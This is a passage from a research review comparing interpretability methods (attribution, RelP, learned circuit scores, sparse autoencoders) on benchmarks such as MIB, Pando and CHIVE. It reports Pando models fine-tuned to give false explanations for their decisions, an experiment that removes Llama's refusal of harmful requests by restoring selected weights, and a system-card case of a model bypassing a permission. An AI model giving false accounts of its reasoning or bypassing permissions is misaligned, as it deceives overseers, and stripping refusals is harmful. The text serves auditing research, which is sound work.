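| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method. Grad-ELLM, which came first, is Huang and Chan's own method and combines gradients with attention.

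Their repair makes every method keep the same expected share of the words, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, which preserves their order, and choose $\alpha$ so that the average comes out right:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and method B gives each word 0.4. A keeps one word on average and B keeps 1.6, although B's scores contain no information about which word matters. For $\pi = 0.4$, A's scores are raised to the power $\alpha = 0.5$, giving 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Both methods now keep 1.6 words on average, but A keeps its top-scoring word 90% of the time, while B keeps that word only 40% of the time. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

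With this repair, random scores came last in the sufficiency test, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. The comprehensiveness test still separates the methods poorly. On average, random scores beat three real methods for one model and two for the other. On a set of short film reviews, random scores came second for one model and first for the other. Huang and Chan found that real methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about one half. They could not tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the tasks at all, or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

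### A faithfulness calculation

Tests of circuits compare three values of the output metric: $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ with everything ablated. Circuit faithfulness is

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The sentence about Mary and John has a logit difference of 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the patch prompt. If ablation means inserting activations from the patch prompt, then $m(\varnothing) = -3.5$. If the circuit alone gives a logit difference of 2.1, its faithfulness is (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. If ablation instead means inserting average activations, and the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, the same circuit score gives a faithfulness of 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6. Faithfulness scores from studies that use different ablations are therefore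 not comparable.

Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the logit difference is then −2.1, completeness is (−2.1 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.2. The ideal is 0. The test is meant to reveal omissions from the circuit, such as missing backup heads, that don't show up in the faithfulness score. It is unrelated to the completeness guarantee of integrated gradients.

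Both scores are averages over prompts, so they can hide failures. A circuit with a logit difference of 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 3.5, the same as the full model. Its faithfulness is therefore 1, even though it gives both answers equal logits on half the prompts.

### The two scores of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same tasks. A method ranks all the components or edges of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model, the two scores are

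$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{Faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{Faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how strongly the circuits support the right answer, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

A random ranking gives a baseline for chance performance. Its circuits usually lack something essential, so faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the model, then rises to 1 for the whole model. The region under that rise is a triangle with area 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25, so CPR is about 0.25 and CMD about 0.75.

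*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for low values at others. The area also uses a linear scale for $k$, so circuits containing at least half the model count for half the score, while circuits smaller than 10% of the model, which researchers usually care about most, count for a tenth.

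Another proposed metric, compactness, measures the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the model therefore counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. Compactness can't exceed 1, but it doesn't capture changes too small to reverse the model's preference.

### Edges in Llama: a tie

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP on MIB with Llama 3.1. They replaced the gradient with RelP's coefficient in the benchmark's two strongest methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two prompts. The table gives CMD scores. The RelP row shows the better of the two versions, averaged over three runs, and the other rows come from the original benchmark.

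| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP's average on the benchmark equals that of plain EAP, which also needs only one backward pass, although Arora, Wu and colleagues describe RelP as the best-performing method. RelP is clearly ahead on the hard science questions and behind on the easy ones and on multiple choice. On the other two tasks, all three methods are nearly perfect. Choosing the better of two versions also gives RelP a small advantage.

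### Learning the scores

Matryoshka attribution doesn't estimate effects at all. It gives each component a score $s_i$, starting at 0, and trains the scores so that circuits of every size work well. At each training step, the method draws a random circuit size $k$ and gives each component the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c)}},$$

choosing the constant $c$ so that the weights sum to $k$. Three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5 need $c = 0$, which gives weights of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. The method then runs the model with each component's output set to a blend of $\alpha_i$ parts its own value and $1 - \alpha_i$ parts its value on the patch prompt. A backward pass shows how to change the scores to raise the logit difference. Because higher scores always get larger weights, the components of a small circuit are also in every larger one, like the nested dolls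 in the name.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues proved that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method's scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Further training accounts for how components behave when others are missing, which gradients at the original prompt cannot show.

### RelP with different attention rules

Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared learned scores with four combinations of LRP rules, which differ only in attention:

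- RelP freezes the attention weights, so no relevance reaches queries and keys.
- RelP+QK lets ordinary gradients through the queries and keys. This is the closest to what Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, since they did not freeze attention.
- AttnLRP also uses queries and keys, but halves the gradient at the two products inside attention.
- RelP+Shapley uses the same halving and adds a softmax rule that conserves relevance.

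The table gives CPR scores on the benchmark's validation set for rankings of whole heads and MLP layers, not edges. "Exact patching" ranks components by their effects in activation patching.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | RelP | RelP+QK | RelP+Shapley | AttnLRP | Exact patching | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.83 |
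| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 1.57 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 2.22 |
| Addition, Llama | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| Subtraction, Llama | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 1.77 |
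| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 2.27 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 2.69 |
| Easy science, Gemma | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| Easy science, Llama | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 2.20 |
| Hard science, Llama | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 2.96 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 2.06 |

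RelP improves on attribution patching in most rows but is at chance level on three, including IOI in GPT-2 small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found high correlations for the same task and model. Much of this apparent conflict comes from freezing attention, which removes the query-key path that IOI depends on. Restoring that path raises RelP's score on that row from 0.25 to 1.41.

The test itself also contributes to low scores. A CPR of 0.25 means that circuits kept failing until they contained more than half the model, and a single misplaced component can cause this. If a ranking puts the first MLP layer near the bottom, almost every circuit lacks that layer, however accurate the other scores are. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to the learned ranking but ranked MLP layers differently.

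Restoring the query-key path lowered RelP's score on all six Llama tasks and left it at 0.25 for IOI in Qwen, so it is not a general solution. AttnLRP, which differs from RelP+QK only in halving the gradient at the two attention products, did well almost everywhere. This fits the earlier argument that double counting at products compounds with depth. It also agrees with Edin and colleagues' finding that the halving contributed most to their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications, which averaged 1.31 here. Integrated gradients with ten steps averaged 1.30, so AttnLRP matched it with a tenth of the backward passes.

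The results for RelP+Shapley are evidence against choosing rules by whether they conserve relevance. AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax, and the rule that prevents this loss lowered the average from 1.32 to 0.56. That rule is also unstable near zero, the problem that led Achtibat and colleagues to reject such rules.

Exact patching averaged 1.15, less than AttnLRP, so a method that agreed perfectly with patching would have scored below one that only approximates it. Patching in the other direction, which restores one original activation in a run on the patch prompt, averaged 0.28. This is barely above chance, as expected if the tasks need many components at once. Agreement with patching and circuit faithfulness are therefore different goals in these tasks, and success at one is limited evidence of success at the other.

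Scores also depend on how a method is implemented. The comparison includes a second version of attribution patching, labelled AtP, which scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten rows it covers, while RelP averaged 0.70 on those rows. AtP probably ranks components by the absolute value of their scores, so its circuits also include components that oppose the answer, which would explain why it never scores above 1. AtP\*, which computes the softmax exactly, scored within 0.03 of AtP wherever both have scores.

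### How much better the learned scores are

Learned scores beat every gradient method in every row, and again on the benchmark's public test set. Learning them doesn't take much more computation, since training on 500 prompt pairs takes 500 backward passes. A control without learning averaged 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, so the improvement comes from updating the scores, not from the random circuit sizes.

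Part of the learned scores' lead comes from the choice of metric, because they are trained on the logit difference, which CPR also measures. On compactness, the learned scores averaged 0.48, integrated gradients 0.47, AttnLRP 0.43, RelP+QK 0.29 and RelP 0.26. The LRP variants rank in the same order as on CPR, but the learned scores' lead almost disappears.

The contrast is greater for edges, where the learned scores reached an average CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. Their compactness was lower, at about 0.83 compared with 0.93, but drawing small circuits more often during training closed most of the compactness gap. Since $|1 - F|$ is never less than $F - 1$, a CPR of 6.59 also implies a CMD of at least about 5.6, far worse than the 0.75 of a random ranking. These circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. They are useful for finding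 the parts that promote an answer, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

Learned scores also describe a whole dataset rather than a single prompt, so they can't replace attribution for explaining a single output. Arora, Acharya and colleagues did not test RelP on edges or individual neurons, so their results don't contradict those of Arora, Wu and colleagues, who tested it on both.

The best evidence for learned scores comes from the different task of finding which weights make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained scores for groups of weights and restored the top 1% to their values before instruction tuning. The model's score on a benchmark for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a test of ordinary instruction following fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. When they selected the 1% with a one-pass variant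 of integrated gradients instead, the compliance score reached 59.5 and the instruction score fell to 47.5. These tests measure what the altered model writes, so the unlimited scale of CPR does not affect them.

### Circuits of single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues' main finding concerns which parts of a model to score. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because circuits seemed to need far fewer features than neurons. But earlier comparisons had often counted the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons. Their study instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the last matrix mixes them together. If that matrix writes one active neuron's value into four entries of the output, a circuit needs one unit when the activations are scored and four when the output entries are.

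One test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. With integrated gradients, circuits of internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed similarly, but somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

RelP closed this remaining gap, giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. For autoencoder features, it improved circuits slightly at the MLP outputs and not at all in the residual stream. Most of the finding therefore comes from counting the right neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with integrated gradients in two Gemma models. RelP also stayed ahead when they used zeros instead of a patch prompt, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had left for future work.

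This version of RelP freezes attention, which did badly in the ranking of heads and MLP layers. Subject-verb agreement may depend less on changes in attention than IOI does, but nobody has compared the two versions on neurons.

RelP also helped find connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues kept about 100,000 edges and retained over 80% of the model's performance. The edge scores worked better when the researchers blocked relevance from passing through MLPs between the two neurons, so that each score measured only a direct effect.

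They then traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

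### Dead salmon

In a neuroscience demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

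Circuit faithfulness has an obvious weakness here because it is a ratio. Suppose an untrained network has a logit difference of 0.02 between "Mary" and "John", and 0 when everything is ablated. Some of its components happen to favour "Mary" and others "John". A circuit made up of only the components that favour "Mary" might have a logit difference of 0.2. Its faithfulness would then be 0.2/0.02 = 10, even though the network has no mechanism for identifying names.

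The objection applies less when attribution scores are used to estimate the effects of interventions. Replacing a component changes the output of a random network too, and a good method should predict that change, so high correlation with patching in an untrained network would not be a fault. The problem arises when a researcher then assigns a meaning to the high-scoring parts, as in the choice of 23 neurons out of 257. The steering experiments partly answer this, since an invented label would be unlikely to predict how the model's answer changes.

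*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. One such alternative is a random network, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* used to test sparse autoencoders in Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, autoencoders for random transformers scored similarly to those for trained ones, both on rebuilding activations and on how well automatic descriptions fitted the features. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

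The studies that rank attribution methods have adopted only some of these controls. Random scores are now a common baseline, and they revealed the flaw in the soft-perturbation metrics. The "random" rows in both MIB comparisons come from randomly ranking a trained model's components, so they test whether a method beats chance at choosing a circuit, but not whether it would find an equally good circuit in a model that had learned nothing. For the neuron circuits, testing this would require running RelP on a Llama model with random weights and checking whether about 200 neurons were again enough.

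Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested whether their learned scores beat each other method by a statistically significant margin across the 12 combinations of task and model, though half of these use the same Llama model and are not independent. They also repeated the training with three random seeds. The average CPR hardly changed, but CPR on the difficult science questions had a standard deviation of 0.43, and the main run's 2.99 was well above the three-run mean of 2.50.

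*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers formal tests for individual circuits, including a minimality test, which checks for unnecessary edges. A published circuit for completing Python documentation passed that test. For two of the known circuits, however, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so a faithful circuit can still include many edges that the behaviour does not need.

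## Attribution against representation readouts when the model's explanation is false or missing

An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote first, but needs other evidence when the explanation is false or missing. To estimate how often reasoning models leave out an influence, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

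The 11.8% figure is rough. Young searched for keywords, so a paraphrased acknowledgement was counted as none, while words like "source" or "consistent" were counted as an acknowledgement even if the model used them for another reason. Some models may also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. The share varied from 2.4% for a professor's opinion to about 38% for hints based on a visual pattern.

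Asking a model why it gave an answer may not reveal what influenced it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) selected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, then asked the model to explain that answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 1% of cases when the hint was the user's opinion about a moral dispute, and in 9% when it was a cue in an exam question.

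### Pando: 720 models with hidden rules

An internal tool can seem useful only because the person using it also asked the model good questions. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they designed the Pando benchmark to control for it. Take the best possible predictor of a model's decision on a new input, given some examples of its decisions and its verbal explanation. If $G$ is the accuracy that a tool's output adds to this predictor, then

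$$0 \le G \le \sqrt{I/2},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool gives about the decision beyond the examples, the explanation and the new input. If it is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already stated its whole rule truthfully, the tool adds no information and the bound is zero. A less than perfect predictor can also gain from a tool that merely helps it notice a pattern in the examples.

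Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned all 720 models from Gemma-2-2B-instruct with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. The hidden rule for the decision is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 3 uses three fields and tests all three for every decision.

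A third of the models learned only to decide. Another third also learned to give the true reason after each decision. The rest still decided by the first tree but learned to give a reason from a second tree, which uses entirely different fields. There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

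Zhong and colleagues test each tool by giving an agent ten inputs, along with the model's decisions and the tool's output for each. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The prompts are the same for every tool.

### One rule, and what the tools return

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with a rule from the policy scenario. The model answers "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Its false explanation is that the user is unauthorised, the request's complexity is above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50. For simplicity, we assume that the answer is "no" if any condition of a rule isn't met.

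| Input | Model's decision | Prediction from the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All six conditions hold | yes | yes |
| The same, but logging is on | no | yes |
| The same, but the user is authorised | yes | no |

The false explanation fits the first input perfectly. Only the other two inputs show that it is wrong, and ten random examples may include few like them. Attribution should help by giving logging a high score and authorisation a low one.

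For each field, the gradient agent receives the gradient norm for logit(yes) − logit(no), summed over the field's tokens. The RelP agent receives the same kind of sum from RelP's backward pass. Pando uses no patch prompt, so it tests RelP's rules as a way to score input words, not as an estimate of activation patching.

Zhong and colleagues also print the outputs for a simpler model, which recommends a car if it is used and had no training in explanation. The input is a used white BMW from 2016, priced at $37,259:

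- **The model's own explanation** is empty. It writes nothing after "yes, because".
- **RelP** gives 7.85 to condition, 6.82 to price, 4.80 to year and less to the other fields, down to 0.91 for colour.
- **The logit lens** ranks "yes" first by layer 12 of 26, which shows the decision but not the reason for it.
- **Sparse autoencoder features**, ranked by gradient, have descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts".

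When Zhong and colleagues kept only features whose descriptions mention cars, "describing condition" was on the list, but "references to the BMW brand and its products" scored higher. RelP ranks the correct field first, narrowly ahead of price. The agent sees the scores for all ten inputs and their averages, so it doesn't have to rely on one narrow lead.

### Scores by tool and type of explanation

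The table gives the share of decisions each agent predicted correctly and its F1 score for naming the right fields. F1 combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the agent named. For example, if the rule uses oversight, logging and risk, and the agent names oversight, logging and trust score, both shares are two thirds, so F1 is 67%.

| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy: no explanation | True | False | F1: no explanation | True | False |
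|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient norm | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Similarity of activations to token embeddings | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
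| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

When the explanation was true, asking the model worked better than any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points over the examples alone, with RelP gaining the most. The other four tools ranged from 2.3 points below that baseline to 0.5 points above it. Each accuracy has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. All agents saw the same models and examples, so the differences between them are probably more certain than those intervals suggest.

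False explanations misled the agent that read them: it named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The RelP agent showed no significant bias towards those fields, but it never saw the explanation. For that agent, the false-explanation condition tests only whether training a model to give false reasons disturbs the attribution scores, and such training doesn't seem to.

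The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in F1 because the scores show which fields matter but not how the rule uses them. A tree of depth 4 has four fields but 15 decision points, and the numerical ones need thresholds. At that depth with no explanation, RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Its largest gain in accuracy was at depth 2, from 83.9% to 90.4%. RelP also helped more when there were fewer examples, with a lead of about 10 points when there were three instead of ten.

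### How much of the gain comes from inside the model

A program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well as RelP. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that do not fit all ten examples, and takes a vote of the remaining trees on each new input. For models with false explanations, its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.7% for RelP. For models with no explanation, its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 79.7% for RelP.

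This program uses the fact that the rule is a tree of depth 4 or less, which an auditor would rarely know. But its success means that the ten examples contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted. Part of RelP's benefit may therefore come from directing GPT-5.1 to the right fields, which a better reasoner could have found without it. RelP still identified the fields better than the program did, with an F1 of 75.6% against 70.7% when the explanation was false and 78.4% against 68.0% when it was missing.

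RelP's lead over the ordinary gradient is less secure than its lead over the readouts. Zhong and colleagues repeated the car scenario with models trained on two other text formats. Across the nine combinations of format and explanation type, RelP was more accurate in five and the ordinary gradient in four. When explanations were missing or false, RelP's gain over the examples alone ranged from 1.1 to 6.3 points.

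Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, a programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tried 78 versions and discarded more than 45 ideas, including autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states. The best version combined RelP scores with the model's own explanation and a search for simple rules that fit the examples. It beat the plain RelP agent by 0.8 to 2 points. It reached 79.5% on models with false explanations, so reading those explanations did not cancel the benefit of the scores.

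### What the scores respond to

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into one number per field. They measured how much of the variation in those numbers came from each of three sources: which field it was, what value the field had, and whether the hidden rule used it. If every field the rule used scored 10 and every other field scored 2, the rule's use of a field would explain all of the variation.

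They did this for 80 car models with no training in explanation, using the five fields that have two possible values. The last column gives the AUROC across all ten fields, which is the probability that a field scores higher when the rule uses it than when it doesn't (guessing gives 0.50).

| Scores from | Share from which field | Added by its value | Added by the rule using it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
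| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.90 |
| Gradient norm | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder features, by activation | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder features, by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

According to Zhong and colleagues, gradients follow how the model computes its decision, while most of the other outputs reflect how it represents the task. A model that reads about a BMW represents the brand whether or not its decision rule uses it, so an agent that sees a BMW feature cannot tell whether the brand is part of the rule.

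RelP's average scores separate the fields in a model's rule from those outside it better than the ordinary gradient's do. Price has an average gradient score of 45.6 in models that ignore it, while colour averages 25.8 in models that use it, so an agent that ranked fields by gradient score could easily choose the wrong one. With RelP, the lowest average for a field in the rule (7.7, for seats) is above the highest average for a field outside it (7.3, for price).

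The results for autoencoder features are harder to interpret because they count only features whose automatic descriptions mention the field. A feature that tracked the car's condition under another description would not have been counted, and the descriptions of the features with the highest gradient scores almost never mentioned any car field. The AUROC of 0.50 may therefore reflect poor descriptions as well as poor features.

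Two of the unsuccessful tools use attribution, which also complicates the conclusion that attribution beats readouts. One ranked autoencoder features by gradient, and the other was circuit tracing. Both score learned features, which someone then has to interpret, whereas the successful methods score the words of the input. Circuit tracing was also handicapped by the length of its output, which Zhong and colleagues filtered and cut to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit.

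### How favourable the test is to attribution

Pando's rules suit input attribution unusually well. Every possible cause is a named field that occupies a few known tokens, so adding up the token scores gives the quantity the agent needs. A model might instead base its decision on a user's tone, or on whether the situation resembles a test. The cause would then not be located in any single phrase, and the scores could spread over the whole prompt. A high score for a phrase would also not show what the model had inferred from it.

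The models are also small and narrowly trained. The autoencoders and transcoders came from the original Gemma, so they might be less suitable for the fine-tuned models. Zhong and colleagues checked this by mixing general text into the training of some car models, which should keep their activations closer to those of the original. The readouts still did not reliably help.

They argue that failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for harder ones. This is a good argument against using the readouts to find which visible input drove a decision. It doesn't apply to tasks where the cause is absent from the prompt, and some readouts have succeeded at those.

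### CHIVE: unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising responses. Claude then edits the prompt, and the system samples new responses to see which edits change the behaviour.

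In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly treated `max` as the upper limit of the result. After Claude renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 response in 30 contained the error, so the original names had caused it.

Each experiment supplies a question with a known answer: would this edit change the behaviour? Karvonen and colleagues gave 1,294 such questions about Gemma to a predictor, along with the original conversation. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moved its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. Some predictors could also use one of three readouts up to five times per question:

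- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder is trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with automatic descriptions.

The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that the predictor rates an edit that matters above one that doesn't.

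| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool uses and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts, but neither change helped.

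The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude changed its yes-or-no prediction on 16% of the questions about edits that mattered and 10% of the rest, mostly to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the errors and improvements roughly cancelled out.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The selected natural-language descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that had no effect. Combining them with the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

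A plausible readout can still mislead. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But the natural-language descriptions at that token were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude wrongly concluded that Gemma had recalled a famous name.

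An attribution score for the tokens of the default setting might have pointed to the copying, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution. They chose the three tools for their success in earlier audits, and they barred interventions such as activation patching because these are close to running the experiment that the predictor has to forecast. That rule would allow taking gradients on the original conversation, but not attribution patching with the edited prompt as the patch prompt, which requires running the model on the edit. They suggest that activations alone may be insufficient for causal questions, which might need access to a model's weights or circuits. CHIVE's results are thus evidence against the readouts, but they do not show whether attribution helps with natural behaviour.

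### Where readouts have helped

All three tools had given auditors an advantage on models with planted secrets. In a typical case, a model is trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The auditor reads which concepts are active as the model starts its reply and picks one that does not appear in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues say such anomalies explain why their own results were different. Narrow fine-tuning leaves concepts in the activations that the prompt does not explain, while the causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt.

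Pando's results refine that explanation. Its models are also narrowly fine-tuned, but readouts did not help, probably because all ten fields are in the prompt. Which method helps seems to depend on whether the hidden cause is a concept missing from the text or a dependence on something visible in it. A readout can reveal a missing concept, but choosing among visible causes requires a measure of influence, such as attribution or an intervention. This account fits both benchmarks, but neither tested it directly, since Pando has no hidden concepts and CHIVE did not include attribution.

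Readouts might also help suggest hypotheses. The natural-language autoencoder's developers published four cases in which it suggested a cause for a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool's output suggested the cause was training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave descriptions of the four behaviours to two Claude models trained before the cases were published. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tool may have made the right hypothesis more credible, but a language model could have proposed it from a description of the behaviour alone.

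The results are relevant to the reports AI companies publish about new models, such as Anthropic's system cards, which use these readouts. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model viewed its bypassing of a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission otherwise, which is a causal claim. They conclude that these tools provide only "suggestive evidence" for such claims. They also note that CHIVE's behaviours are mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, and that readouts may work better on sophisticated behaviour such as deceiving a grader.

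### Tracing a suggestion that the model does not mention

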